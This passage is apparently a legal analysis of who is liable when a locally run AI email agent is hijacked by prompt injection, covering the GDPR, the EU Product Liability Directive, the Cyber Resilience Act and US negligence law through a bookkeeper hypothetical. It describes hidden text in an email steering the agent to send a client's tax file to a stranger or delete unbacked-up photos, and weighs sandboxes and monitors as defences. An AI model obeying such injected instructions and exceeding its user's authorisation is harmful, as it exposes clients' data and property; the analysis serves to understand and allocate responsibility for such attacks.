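Bristows' *GDPR more CJEU decisions on compensation for non-material damage* describes an earlier ruling about a hacked trading app, in which the Court said that harm from a data breach is not by nature less significant than a physical injury. But awards for loss of control alone tend to be low. In 2024 the German court suggested about €100 for people whose data outsiders had collected from Facebook. The EU's General Court awarded a scientist far more, €50,000, in October 2025 over a press release by the EU's anti-fraud office, but Latham & Watkins' *GCEU Awards €50,000 in Non‑Material Damages for Unlawful OLAF Data Disclosure* points out that different rules apply to private companies. For a single client with no financial loss, a lawsuit against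 the bookkeeper may cost more than it brings in.

### Which parties are controllers or processors

The bookkeeper is normally the controller, having chosen to use an agent for client correspondence, connected it to the mailbox and given it access to the folder. The agent's autonomy does not change this. According to Inside Privacy's *Spanish Supervisory Authority Issues Detailed Guidance on Agentic AI and GDPR Compliance*, the Spanish authority treats an agent as a technical means and attributes its actions to whoever deploys it and determines its purposes.

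In some jobs the bookkeeper is a processor instead, for example when running a company's payroll on the company's instructions. The company is then the controller, but Article 32 applies to processors too. If both are responsible for a leak, an employee can claim the whole loss from either, and the one who pays can recover a share from the other.

AEPD also notes that when an agent runs entirely locally, "there would be no further liability analysis". This means the controller has no outside companies whose roles it must work out, but it keeps all its own obligations. An email agent rarely runs entirely locally, because an email provider carries the messages, usually as a processor.

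A is neither a controller nor a processor of the client's data, because it only published a file and the data is processed on the bookkeeper's computer. A may separately be the controller of personal data it used in training. B is in the same position as A as long as its scaffold sends no client data back, and OpenClaw's update check sends none.

There is a respectable argument that B is a joint controller, meaning one of several parties who decide together why and how to process data. B decides much of the "how", including what the agent stores in its memory and whether it asks before running a command. The Court has also held that a joint controller doesn't need access to the data. In C-604/22 (2024), it found that an advertising industry body could be a joint controller because it set the rules its members followed when recording people's consent.

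But that body shaped its members' processing for its own purposes. B has no purpose of its own in reading the bookkeeper's email, and the bookkeeper can change B's settings and even its code. Recital 78 of the GDPR also suggests that product makers aren't normally controllers. It says only that makers should be "encouraged" to consider data protection when they design products, whereas controllers have binding duties.

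C's status depends on what it does after the sale. If it supplies an installer and never sees the data, it is in the same position as B. If it offers remote support or stores backups of client files, it becomes a processor with its own duty to secure the data. If it uses customers' logs to train its next model, it is a controller for that use. C therefore has an incentive to collect nothing, because that minimizes its exposure under the GDPR, even though collecting logs could help it spot hijacks across its customers.

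### When a private user's agent leaks a friend's data

Suppose a private person uses an agent to sort personal email, and a hijacker gets it to send out a friend's letters about a divorce. Under Article 2(2)(c), the GDPR doesn't apply to a person's "purely personal or household activity". Recital 18 gives correspondence as an example, so the friend probably has no GDPR claim against the agent's owner.

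The friend could argue that the data left the household when a stranger received them. In 2003, under the GDPR's predecessor, the Court decided that a Swedish church volunteer could not rely on the household exemption after publishing details about her colleagues on a website. Unlike the volunteer, the agent's owner did not choose to publish anything, only to manage private email. Using the agent for even a little business would weaken the owner's position, because the activity would no longer be purely personal.

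Recital 18 also says that the GDPR still applies to controllers and processors that provide the means for household processing. Providing those means doesn't by itself make A, B or C a controller or processor. The recital does cover the email provider, but a provider that delivered an ordinary-looking message from its customer's own account has probably done nothing wrong.

If the model had been hosted, the company running it would also have processed the friend's letters and would have had to keep them secure. The friend could have sued that company, but would still have had to show that it infringed the GDPR. Running the model locally keeps the letters away from such a company, but also leaves the friend with one fewer possible defendant.

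The attacker remains liable but is hard to find. The friend can sue the owner for carelessness under national law, though few people would want to sue a friend. The friend can also try a similar claim against one of the makers. The friend can claim under the PLD only if the leak leads to a listed type of damage, such as a certified illness.

### Trade secrets and business data

If the leaked folder holds a company's price list instead of a person's tax file, the company can't claim compensation under the PLD, which compensates only natural persons, or under Article 82 of the GDPR, which protects personal data.

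The EU's Trade Secrets Directive allows claims against people who unlawfully obtain, use or disclose a secret and knew, or ought to have known, that they were doing so. This fits the attacker well but the bookkeeper less well, because the attacker tricked the bookkeeper's agent and the bookkeeper did not knowingly disclose anything. The company could still argue that the bookkeeper ought to have known this might happen.

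The company will therefore rely mainly on its contract with the bookkeeper, which probably includes a duty of confidentiality. It has no contract with A, B or C, so it would need to use national tort law against them, the general law on compensation for wrongs outside a contract. German law generally doesn't compensate pure economic loss caused by carelessness, with some exceptions, and many US courts apply a similar restriction. French law has no such general bar.

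### Why the makers are mostly outside the rules on leaks

B and C control most of the measures that still work when a model follows an attacker's instructions, but neither normally has to pay compensation for a leak under the PLD or the GDPR. The bookkeeper normally does, despite being unable to rewrite the monitor or retrain the model. A bookkeeper who has paid the client can't easily pass the cost on. The GDPR gives a right of recourse only against other controllers and processors involved in the same processing. Under the PLD, the bookkeeper could at most take over the client's rights, and the client has none for a leak. That leaves a claim under general contract or tort law, such as one against C for selling a bad installer.

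The PLD's recitals give some reasons for this division. The directive aims to protect people's health and property, and it leaves data leaks to the GDPR, which already gives victims a right to compensation. Recital 22 mentions the worry about too many lawsuits only for professional data, but that worry would be at least as strong for leaks. If all 6 million people in the Bulgarian case had won the €510 that VB asked for, the total would have been about €3 billion. That sum would ruin most software companies, and the PLD doesn't allow countries to cap a manufacturer's liability.

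The GDPR focuses on controllers for a different reason. In the Bulgarian ruling, the Court of Justice of the European Union reasoned that people's protection depends on the measures controllers take, so controllers need a strong incentive to do everything they can. The bookkeeper knows the folder contains tax files and can keep the agent out of it, but the model's maker doesn't know whether the model will sort newsletters or medical records. Makers who were liable for every leak might also want to monitor how people use their software, which would defeat the purpose of running it locally.

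These are good reasons to hold the bookkeeper responsible for what the agent can access, but they are weaker for flaws that only B or C could have found. The argument that the GDPR already covers leaks also fails when the owner is a private person, or when the bookkeeper took every reasonable precaution and the attack still worked.

Controllers could in principle pass the pressure on to makers by refusing to buy insecure products. The AEPD expects them to review contracts, test what they use and look for alternatives. A bank can demand security tests before signing with a supplier, but a bookkeeper who downloads a free scaffold has no contract to negotiate and can do little more than choose another scaffold.

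## When a hijackable agent is a defective product

The PLD doesn't cover a leak as such, but a hijacked agent can cause damage that it does cover. The hidden text in the email might tell C's agent to delete the bookkeeper's family photos, which have no backup, or the agent might send out the tax file and the client might develop a certified psychological illness. In either case, the consolidated text of the PLD, the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), requires the injured person to prove the damage, a defect in the product, and a causal link between the two.

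### What people may expect of an agent

Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The test is objective. In recital 30, the European Parliament and Council refer to the expectations of "the public at large", so neither the bookkeeper's blind trust nor a security researcher's pessimism sets the standard. Usefulness is also irrelevant, so writing terrible emails doesn't make an agent defective in this sense, though deleting files on a stranger's orders may.

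Courts must consider all the circumstances, including how C presents the agent, its foreseeable uses, and the cybersecurity rules that apply to it. According to recital 32, a security weakness can make a product defective, and a manufacturer who designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes. So it won't help C that nobody programmed the agent to delete photos.

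C's best argument is that no agent resists every injection, and people aren't entitled to expect the impossible. Gerhard Wagner, a law professor at Humboldt University in Berlin, supports part of this in an April 2026 opinion for the Bundestag, Germany's parliament. A court judges a product's safety as of the day it came onto the market, so safety technology that becomes available later doesn't make it defective. Under Article 7(3), a product also isn't defective merely because a better one exists. The bookkeeper therefore can't win just by showing that Claude Opus 4.5 resists attacks that fool C's small Qwen model.

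But this argument treats the model as the product, and the bookkeeper got a whole agent from C. Most people have never heard of a context window, and they would reasonably expect that a stranger can't erase their photos by emailing them. C could come close to meeting that expectation even with an imperfect model, because sandboxes and monitors already exist. An agent that can delete any file with no check outside the model is probably defective, while one with a careful monitor that fails against one rare attack probably isn't. A court might demand more of an agent that handles something more dangerous than bookkeeping, such as a patient's medication.

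Under recital 31, warnings can't make an otherwise defective product safe, and a manufacturer can't avoid liability by listing every conceivable side effect. A notice like NVIDIA's, which tells users to proceed at their own risk, would therefore not make a defective installer from C safe. How C presents the product still matters, because people may expect less safety from a kit offered to programmers for experiments than from one advertised as an office assistant.

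Under Recital 31, a product's foreseeable use also includes foreseeable lapses of concentration. This makes it harder to defend any design that relies on the user to approve each action. In the Anthropic study of permission requests, few developers refused a plainly dangerous command, so a bookkeeper who clicks "yes" without reading is doing what most people do.

When a product is meant to prevent damage, a court must also consider whether it did. The recitals give the example of a smoke alarm. If C sells a separate filter meant to stop injections, the court must take into account that the filter let one through.

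The PLD covers an agent's actions more readily than its words. Recital 13 excludes information, and Wagner concludes that a chatbot's grossly wrong medical advice creates no product liability even if someone falls ill. By the same reasoning, C has a good defence if the hidden text makes the agent advise the bookkeeper to delete the folder and the bookkeeper does so, but not if the agent deletes the folder itself.

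### When C breaks a safety rule

A product can also be defective because it lacks the safety that the law requires, which from December 2027 will include the CRA's security requirements. If C first sells an installer in 2028 with the sandbox off and no other protection, the bookkeeper can point to C's breach of those requirements without having to discuss what the public expects.

It isn't clear how much the breach helps the bookkeeper. Article 7(1) treats a product without the legally required safety as defective, so C would lose on this point once the breach is proved. But Article 10(2)(b) requires a court only to *presume* a defect when a product breaks a mandatory safety rule, so C could still try to show that the agent was safe for some other reason. Wagner points out that the two provisions conflict and thinks the EU's Court of Justice will have to choose between them.

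The presumption also applies only if the rule is meant to protect against the kind of damage that occurred. The CRA requires products to protect stored data from unauthorised changes, which fits the deleted photos well. Confidentiality rules are less obviously meant to protect the client's mental health.

### Which makers are liable

C is liable as the manufacturer of the finished agent, including for defective components it built in. Under recital 15, this includes B's scaffold even if B supplied it non-commercially and is not liable itself. According to the explanatory memorandum to Germany's implementing bill, published by the Bundestag, only the maker of the finished product is liable in that case.

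This is stricter than the CRA's duty of due diligence. If a bug in B's code makes the installer unsafe and the photos are lost, C has to pay for them even if reasonable checks wouldn't have caught the bug.

A can be liable alongside C if A's release counts as commercial supply and no open-source exemption applies. Under Article 8(1)(b), the maker of a defective component is liable if the component was built into a product within the product maker's control and made that product defective. A and C would then be jointly and severally liable, so the client could claim the whole loss from either.

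Under the German reasons, a component maker can be liable even if the component isn't a product in its own right. This point is mainly about online services, but the reasoning also fits weights, which might be data rather than software. If weights aren't software, A can't rely on an exemption for free and open-source software. Arguing that weights aren't software could therefore hurt A here even though it helps A under the CRA, but A could still try to show that it never supplied the weights commercially.

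### When the user chooses the model

When C sells a scaffold and leaves the choice of model to the bookkeeper, C is liable for a defective model only if the connection is within its control, meaning that C makes the connection itself or authorises or consents to it. According to recital 18, a manufacturer doesn't consent merely by making a connection technically possible, recommending certain brands, or not prohibiting a component.

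A menu of recommended models is therefore not enough, but a setup routine that downloads a recommended model, as OpenClaw's can, goes further. In Recital 50's example, a manufacturer presents its smart television as including a video app, even though the buyer has to download the app from another company's website. The manufacturer is liable for defects in the app. C is in much the same position if it advertises a complete assistant and its setup routine downloads the model.

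| How the model gets into the agent | Within C's control? | Who answers for a defect in the model |
|---|---|---|
| C ships it with the scaffold | Yes | C, and A if the PLD covers A |
| C's setup routine downloads it | Probably | C, and A if the PLD covers A |
| C recommends it and the user installs it separately | Probably not | A, if the PLD covers A and weights are a product |
| The user installs a model C never mentioned | No | A, if the PLD covers A and weights are a product |

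The condition in the last two rows comes from recital 36. When someone connects a component outside the product maker's control, the injured person can claim from the component's maker only if the component is itself a product. If weights are data, or if A released them as non-commercial open-source software, nobody is liable under the PLD for a defect in the model.

C can still be liable for its own scaffold. Under Article 7(2)(d), a court must consider the foreseeable effects on the scaffold of other products that people can be expected to use with it. C knows that its customers will connect small models, which are often easy to hijack. If the scaffold gives any model unrestricted power to delete files, it may be defective whichever model the bookkeeper picks. Whether C ships a default model or lets customers choose one decides whether C is liable for the model, but in both cases C has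 to design its scaffold for the models that people will realistically use.

### When the maker is outside the EU

Many widely used open-weight models come from companies in China or the United States. When a manufacturer is outside the EU, Article 8 lets the injured person also claim from the importer, meaning whoever "places a product from a third country on the Union market".

Downloads often have no importer. If the bookkeeper downloads the weights directly from a Chinese company's page, the company itself is the first to supply them in the EU, and the bookkeeper supplies them to nobody. If C, a European business, puts the weights into its installer, C could count as the importer of the component, but this adds little because C is already liable as the manufacturer of the agent. The importer rule is more useful when C is outside the EU. If C is American and a French shop is the first to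 sell its installer in the EU, the shop is the importer, and the shop's customers can claim from it as they could from C.

The manufacturer's authorised representative in the EU can also be liable. The AI Act requires providers outside the EU to appoint a representative for their general-purpose models, except for open-source models without systemic risk. The PLD defines the role broadly enough that a representative appointed for the AI Act might be liable for a defective model. This liability may be of little use to victims. In comments to the Bundestag, the German consumer federation vzbv complains that the representatives companies name far too often don't exist.

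If there is no importer or representative, the injured person can turn to a "fulfilment service provider", a business that does at least two of warehousing, packaging, addressing and dispatching. A court would probably not extend this definition to a site that hosts models, because although the site stores files and sends them out, the definition was plainly written for parcels. The bookkeeper can always sue the foreign releaser, if it is liable, but may have trouble collecting the money.

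### Retrained models and home-made agents

Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control and supplies it commercially is liable as its manufacturer. For software, the threshold for a substantial modification comes first from product safety law such as the CRA. A company that retrains A's model on invoices and weakens its resistance to injection may therefore become the manufacturer of the retrained model. The company can escape liability by proving that the defect is in a part it didn't affect, but as under the CRA, this is unlikely to help it.

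Courts will probably require more than an open licence before they treat a retrained model as within A's control. A maker's control includes modifications that it "authorises or consents to", and A's licence authorises everyone to modify the weights. A literal reading would therefore put every retrained copy within A's control, and the company that retrained the model wouldn't be its manufacturer under this rule. That makes little sense, since A may never hear of the changes. Recital 18 already requires more than general openness before a maker has consented to the connection of a component, and the same approach would suit modifications.

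The bookkeeper may also be liable as a manufacturer. A person who supplies nothing to anyone usually isn't a manufacturer, but the PLD's definition includes someone who makes a product "for their own use". The directive also covers unsold products once someone first uses them in the course of a commercial activity. A client could argue that a bookkeeper who connected weights and a scaffold, and then used the result for work, meets both conditions.

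Recital 26 gives lifts, machinery and medical devices as examples of products that may go into use without being sold first. The argument that the bookkeeper "developed" a product seems weak if they only followed a setup guide, but stronger if they retrained the model or wrote new tools for it.

### Defences

Under Article 11(1)(e), a manufacturer isn't liable if the state of scientific and technical knowledge made the defect impossible to discover. The standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible, so C can't defend itself by saying it hadn't read the research.

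This defence does not cover ordinary prompt injection. It depends on whether the defect could be discovered, not whether it could be fixed, and researchers have written about this weakness since 2022. The vzbv also distinguishes a danger that nobody could recognise from a known danger that nobody knows how to prevent. The lack of a complete cure matters only at the earlier stage, when the court decides how much safety people may expect.

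C might raise the defence if the attack technique was completely new, but a court could find that the underlying weakness was well known. Wagner knows of no case in 40 years in which a manufacturer used the defence successfully under the German product liability act. Finland will continue to exclude it altogether, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), while Germany is keeping it for most products.

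A has a better defence of its own. A component maker isn't liable if the defect is attributable to the design of the finished product, or to instructions from that product's maker. A can say that its model only produces text, and that C decided to let that text trigger file deletions without any check. This argument is strong because C could have made the agent safe without changing the model. It is weaker if A promoted the model for unattended agents or published test results that made it look safer than it was, because C may have relied on A's claims when designing the agent.

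Manufacturers also have a defence if the law required the defective feature. No law requires agents to follow instructions from strangers, so C can't use it.

### Missing updates

A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when the product came onto the market. This defense doesn't help if C's agent was easy to hijack from the start, but it could if the agent was reasonably safe in 2027 and became unsafe in 2029 because attackers had improved.

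Article 11(2) removes the defence if the defect is a lack of updates that were necessary for safety and within the manufacturer's control. C clearly has control if its installer has an update function. A's position is harder to judge, because A can publish new weights but can't install them on anyone's computer.

The definition of control supports the bookkeeper's case. It covers a manufacturer with "the ability to supply software updates or upgrades", and publishing a new version is a way of supplying an update. Recital 51 treats installation separately, so a manufacturer isn't liable for a missing update that it supplied but the owner didn't install. This suggests that A could protect itself by publishing a more resistant version, even if thousands of people kept using the old one.

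A could argue that new weights are a new model, not an update. This is fair when the new model is three times the size and won't run on the bookkeeper's computer. A could also argue that the ability to publish an improved version can't be a sign of control, because anyone can do that with an open model. This is less convincing, because users look to A for the next official version. But the PLD doesn't say when a company that has moved on to other models loses control of an old one.

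If a manufacturer keeps control of a product after releasing it, a court can also judge the product's safety by the standards of the day that control ended, which are likely to be higher than those at release. C can't avoid this by leaving out the update function, because the CRA will require C to supply security updates.

### Proving the case without logs

The PLD helps people who don't understand how a product works. Under Article 9, someone with a plausible claim can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. C might have to hand over its risk assessment, the results of its injection tests and its reasons for leaving the sandbox off. If C refuses, the court must presume that the agent was defective.

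But C can disclose only what it has, and it may never have seen the agent's logs, which are on the bookkeeper's computer. If the bookkeeper is suing over the photos, that isn't a big problem, because C can ask for the logs to prepare its defence. If the sick client is suing C, the bookkeeper is a third party, and the PLD leaves disclosure by third parties to national law. The bookkeeper may not want to share the logs, since they could also support a GDPR claim against the bookkeeper.

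The logs may also be gone. Their absence leads to different results depending on the cause:

- If C's agent never had a logging function that the law required, recital 46 treats this as a breach that leads to a presumption of defect. The CRA requires products to record security-relevant activity, so this will matter from December 2027.
- If the agent kept logs and the bookkeeper or the attacker deleted them, C has broken no rule and there is no presumption on this ground.

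Two other rules could help in the second case. A court must presume a defect if an "obvious malfunction" caused the damage during foreseeable use. The recitals' example is an exploding glass bottle. An agent that deletes photos when its owner asked it to check the mail looks like an obvious malfunction, while one that sends an attachment to the wrong person looks much more like an ordinary mistake. C could argue that nothing malfunctioned, since the model followed text as models do, but this is unlikely to persuade a judge.

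The other rule, Article 10(4), applies when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. The claimant then only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely. Under Recital 48, people suing over an AI system don't have to explain how its characteristics make proof difficult. Reed Smith notes that Finland and Sweden have proposed wording that could make this rule easier to use, although it's doubtful that the directive allows them to. C can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

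The local model's weights on the bookkeeper's disk don't change unless someone replaces them, so if the email survives, an expert can run it through the same model with the same settings and see how often the attack works. This is harder with a hosted model that the company has since updated. A successful test doesn't prove that the email caused this particular deletion, but once the defect is established, a court must presume that the defect caused the damage if the damage is typical of that defect.

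One successful case could help many others, because Recital 30 allows a court to find a product defective if it belongs to the same production series as one already proven defective. Copies of the same software version are even more alike than two kettles from the same factory, unless their owners have changed the settings.

### The attacker's fault and the user's

C can't reduce its liability by blaming the attacker. Under Article 13(1), liability stays the same when a third party's act contributed to the damage, and recital 55 gives the example of someone who exploits a security vulnerability. The injured person must still show that the agent was defective, and a successful attack doesn't prove that on its own.

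The injured person's own fault can reduce or eliminate the compensation. If C supplied an update that would have stopped the attack, and the bookkeeper ignored it for a year, a court could reduce the compensation for the photos. It could do the same if the bookkeeper switched off the sandbox after a clear explanation of the risk. Clicking "approve" too quickly is a weaker ground for a reduction, because C should have expected it.

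The client, by contrast, never used the agent and had no update to install. The bookkeeper's carelessness is therefore the act of a third party, like the attacker's, and C owes the client the full amount. The exception for people "for whom the injured person is responsible" is unlikely to cover a self-employed bookkeeper. C may be able to recover part of the money from the bookkeeper under national law. The PLD therefore protects an outsider better than it protects the customer who chose the product, provided that the outsider has suffered damage it covers.

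### Contracts and recourse

Under Article 15, no contract can limit or exclude liability to the injured person. If the bookkeeper accepts terms that cap C's liability at the price of the installer, the cap has no effect on a PLD claim for the photos.

Contracts matter more between the businesses. A company that has paid the injured person can seek recourse from others who are liable under the PLD, and national law governs how they divide the cost. C could try to recover from A if A's weights were a defective component. It has no such claim against B, because a non-commercial author isn't liable under the PLD.

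C can also agree in advance, by contract, not to seek recourse from a software company that was a micro or small enterprise when it put its component on the market. A small enterprise has fewer than 50 staff and no more than €10 million in turnover or assets, counted together with partner and linked companies. Most makers of large models wouldn't qualify, but a three-person firm that sells a plug-in for reading invoices would. The agreement binds only C, so the client could still claim from the small firm directly. It isn't clear whether a standard disclaimer in a free licence, which C accepts by downloading a file, counts as such an agreement.

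### Which products the new rules cover

The PLD applies to products that come onto the market after 8 December 2026. The original text said "after 9 December", so neither the old directive nor the new one would have covered products first supplied on that day. The Council of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* corrected the date.

Those rules come from a 1985 directive and still apply to earlier products. They are much less helpful to someone whose agent was hijacked. The old directive doesn't mention software, so lawyers have long argued over whether a downloaded program is a product. It doesn't list damage to data, and it excludes the first €500 of property damage. It also has no rules on disclosure and no special rule for missing updates.

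It is uncertain which date counts for software that changes constantly. If courts count by version, as the Commission does in its CRA guidance, a model that A first released in 2025 stays under the old rules even if the bookkeeper downloads it in 2028. A court could instead treat each download as a separate item, but counting by version seems more natural for identical copies of a file.

If C first sells its installer in 2027, the installer is a new product and C is liable for all of it under the new rules, including the weights from 2025. A could argue that only the 1985 rules apply to A because its component came onto the market earlier. A substantial modification brings an old installer under the new rules, but a small update doesn't.

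The injured person has three years to sue from when they learned, or should have learned, about the damage, the defect and who is liable. The right to compensation normally ends ten years after the product came onto the market.

EU countries had until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, and many were late. In late summer, Reed Smith counted three that had finished: Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania. Twelve more had drafts, while Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no publicly known progress. *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026) reports that Germany's Bundestag has since passed the new act, in October, and that it applies from 9 December. Austria consulted on a draft until 12 November, but its government had not sent a bill to parliament by 4 December, according to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026).

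Victims can lose their claim if their country is late in writing the directive into national law, because a directive binds governments and people generally can't rely on it directly against a private company. If the Austrian parliament still hasn't acted by January 2027, a bookkeeper in Vienna whose photos disappear that month would have to sue under the existing Austrian law. Austrian courts must interpret that law in line with the directive as far as possible, but they can't rewrite it. If the bookkeeper loses for that reason, they may only be able to sue the Austrian state for missing the deadline.

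## Negligence, licence disclaimers and the debate over software liability

A client whose tax file has leaked can't sue under the PLD for the leak itself, and the GDPR usually gives a claim only against the bookkeeper. To get money from A, B or C, the client would normally have to prove negligence. The United States has no general counterpart to the GDPR, so an American client would probably sue the bookkeeper for negligence too.

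### What the client has to prove

In a negligence claim, the client has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused a loss that the law compensates. Under California's general rule, people are responsible for injuries that result from their "want of ordinary care or skill", according to a legislative analysis of a 2025 state bill.

Suppose everyone involved is in California and the client sues C. To show a breach, the client would ask what a careful supplier would have done, and could point to easy precautions such as a fixed rule against sending attachments to new addresses. C might answer that other suppliers don't do this either, which would help C but not settle the matter, because a whole industry can be careless. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a US appeals court held the owners of two tugboats liable for cargo lost in a storm because the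 tugs had no working radios to pick up weather reports, even though few tugs carried them at the time.

The law professor Ryan Calo told Axios that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers if they see AI as socially useful. Claimants would then have to prove negligence while norms for safe AI are still emerging. The norms on hijacking, however, are already fairly well developed. OpenClaw tells owners to assume that an attacker can manipulate the model, so C would struggle to claim that the industry was unaware of the risk.

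The client also has to base the claim on a mistake that probably caused the loss. C left the sandbox off, which looks bad, but switching it on might not have stopped the email. The missing check on recipients is a stronger basis, because strict monitors stopped most attacks in the tests by Aljumaily and colleagues, and a civil court only has to find that a precaution would more likely than not have prevented the loss. Showing that A's carelessness caused the leak is harder. The client would need evidence that A could have trained a model of that size to resist the attacker's email, and that the attacker wouldn't simply have sent another.

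A court doesn't always need to know how a model works to find fault. Anat Lior, another law professor, told Axios that a court may infer fault from the mere fact that a self-driving car ran a red light. A court could draw the same inference when an agent emails a tax file to a stranger, but that wouldn't identify who was careless. Yao (2026) makes a related point about foreseeability in *Acting with AI*. Everyone can foresee that agents will sometimes go wrong, which may be enough to establish that some duty exists but doesn't help a court divide the fault between several parties.

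Yao proposes using the log of the agent's actions to find the point where the agent departed from what its user had authorised. In the bookkeeper's case, that point is easy to find because it comes right after the model reads the stranger's email. But none of Yao's four example cases involves an outsider who gives the agent instructions. The log would show that the hidden text redirected the agent, but not whether A, B, C or the bookkeeper should have stopped it.

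### Whether the makers owe strangers a duty

The client never dealt with A, B or C, but that stopped being a good defence for physical dangers long ago. In *MacPherson v. Buick Motor Co.* (1916), a wheel made by another company collapsed on a car that Buick had sold to a dealer, who sold it to MacPherson. New York's highest court still held Buick liable, because a badly built car is dangerous and Buick could have found the defect by inspecting the wheel. C is in a similar position when it builds someone else's model into its installer.

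But a leaked tax file doesn't physically injure anyone. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) cites the American Law Institute's Restatement on negligence, an influential summary of US case law, which imposes a duty of reasonable care on anyone whose conduct creates a risk of *physical* harm. State courts disagree about whether there is any duty for leaked data.

In *Department of Labor v. McConnell* (2019), Georgia's Supreme Court refused to recognise a general duty to protect people's personal information. A state employee had accidentally emailed a spreadsheet with the names and social security numbers of more than 4,700 people to about 1,000 recipients. By contrast, Pennsylvania's Supreme Court held in *Dittman v. UPMC* (2018) that an employer must take reasonable care of sensitive data that it keeps on computers connected to the internet. Hackers had stolen the data of about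 62,000 current and former staff from UPMC, a medical employer, and used it to file false tax returns.

Both defendants had collected the data themselves, so *Dittman* is a useful precedent against the bookkeeper, who asked the client for the file, but less so against the makers, who never had it. C has the closest connection of the three, especially if it advertises its installer to bookkeepers and so knows whose files the agent will handle.

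A and B could also argue that a duty to everyone would be ruinous. In *Kuciemba v. Victory Woodworks* (2023), California's Supreme Court accepted that a worker who catches COVID-19 might foreseeably infect people at home, but held that employers owe those people no duty to prevent it, partly because such a duty could bring a flood of claims. Weights with millions of downloads raise the same concern. The client could reply that A can make the successors to all those copies safer with one training run, whereas an employer can't control an epidemic. That reply is reasonable, but a judge worried about limitless liability may not accept it.

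### Why lost money is hard to recover

Even if C owes the client a duty, many US courts apply the economic-loss rule and don't award compensation for pure economic loss in negligence cases. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), local businesses lost customers after a leak from an underground gas storage facility drove thousands of people from their homes. California's Supreme Court held that the businesses couldn't recover the lost income because they had suffered no injury or property damage. Money that a fraudster takes using a tax file is also pure economic loss.

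The rule has exceptions. In *J'Aire Corp. v. Gregory* (1979), a contractor hired by the owner of an airport building finished renovating it late, and a restaurant renting space there lost business. The same court let the restaurant sue because the work was meant to affect it and the harm was foreseeable. The client could compare C to the contractor, since C sells an installer for handling clients' files. The comparison doesn't work for A, who released a general-purpose model for no particular group. Pennsylvania's Supreme Court went further in *Dittman*, holding that the economic-loss rule doesn't apply when the duty exists independently of any contract.

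The client's case is even harder if nobody has misused the file yet. US negligence law usually awards little for distress without a physical injury, so worries that might bring a small award under the GDPR may bring nothing. The client may also be unable to sue in federal court. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the US Supreme Court let people sue a credit agency over misleading reports about them if the agency had sent the reports to others, but not if the reports had stayed in its files. The client is closer to the first group, because a stranger has the tax file. State courts have their own rules on who may sue.

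### Blaming the attacker or the agent

C would argue that a criminal caused the leak. A superseding cause is a later act that relieves an earlier wrongdoer of liability. A crime often qualifies, but not if the risk of that crime is what made the defendant's conduct negligent. In *Kline v. 1500 Massachusetts Avenue Apartment Corp.* (1970), a federal appeals court held a landlord liable for an intruder's attack on a tenant in a hallway. The landlord had cut back on security while crime in the building was rising. *Dittman* applied similar reasoning to hackers.

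This helps the client a great deal. A recipient check is there almost entirely to stop someone from misusing the agent, so a supplier who carelessly left it out can't easily claim the misuse was unforeseeable. OpenClaw's own warnings about prompt injection are evidence that everyone in the supply chain could foresee the attack. More hijacks would strengthen this evidence. Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* reports that legal experts take the same view of agents that hack other systems without an attacker's instructions.

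California no longer lets defendants blame the agent. Under AB 316, in effect since January 2026 as California Legislature's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system may not argue that the AI autonomously caused the harm. The Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025) mentions chatbots that coaxed children into self-harm, so the bill's sponsor had dangers other than hijacking in mind. But the wording covers A, C and the bookkeeper, and probably B, if a scaffold counts as part of an AI system.

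AB 316 changes less in a hijack than it might seem to. A defendant may still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. A hijacked agent did what an attacker told it to do, so C has little reason to claim that the agent acted autonomously. C would argue that the attacker caused the leak and that the bookkeeper gave the agent too much access, and the law allows both arguments.

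The bookkeeper's carelessness may reduce what C ends up paying without reducing what the client can collect from C. In California, each liable defendant can owe a victim's entire financial loss, while damages for harms such as distress are split according to fault.

### What an "as is" licence can exclude

Nearly every free licence contains a disclaimer. The MIT licence, which OpenClaw uses, provides the software "as is" and excludes liability "whether in an action of contract, tort or otherwise". The Apache 2.0 licence, which some open-weight models use, has a similar clause but allows exceptions required by law, citing gross negligence as an example.

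These clauses can stop C and the bookkeeper from suing A or B for ordinary carelessness. They don't stop the client, who never downloaded anything or agreed to any terms. The PLD bans such exclusions even against an injured person who agreed to them.

Disclaimers have limits even between the parties to a licence. In *City of Santa Barbara v. Superior Court* (2007), California's Supreme Court refused to enforce a waiver of liability for gross negligence, meaning extreme carelessness. Similar rules have affected software companies. After a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of computers in July 2024, the airline Delta sued. CrowdStrike relied on its contract, but in May 2025 a Georgia judge let Delta's claim for gross negligence go ahead. Delta alleged that CrowdStrike would have found the error by testing the update on a single computer. If C sold an email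 agent without ever testing it against a malicious email, the bookkeeper could make a similar allegation.

The bookkeeper may not have accepted the licence. In *Specht v. Netscape* (2002), users downloaded a free program from a page that showed the licence terms only to people who scrolled down past the download button. A US appeals court held that the users hadn't agreed to those terms. The same problem could arise if an assistant downloads a model during setup and the user never sees a licence for the weights.

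Some licences include terms meant to pass liability on to users, as well as disclaiming it. Meta's licence for Llama 3.1 requires users to indemnify Meta (cover its losses) against third-party claims over their use of the model. If the client sued Meta, Meta could therefore try to make the bookkeeper pay. Apache 2.0 has a narrower indemnity. A company like C may offer its customers a warranty, but only on its own behalf, and it must cover any liability that the original contributors incur because of that warranty.

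Under German law, standard terms can't exclude liability for intent or gross negligence. German lawyers often treat free software as a gift, and a donor is generally liable only for intent and gross negligence even without a disclaimer, so A and B may have little need for one there.

### Whether AI is a product in US law

Under strict product liability, the client would not have to prove carelessness, but the rule applies only to products. The Restatement that Mukherjee and Chang cite defines a product as "tangible personal property distributed commercially", and model weights are hard to fit within that definition.

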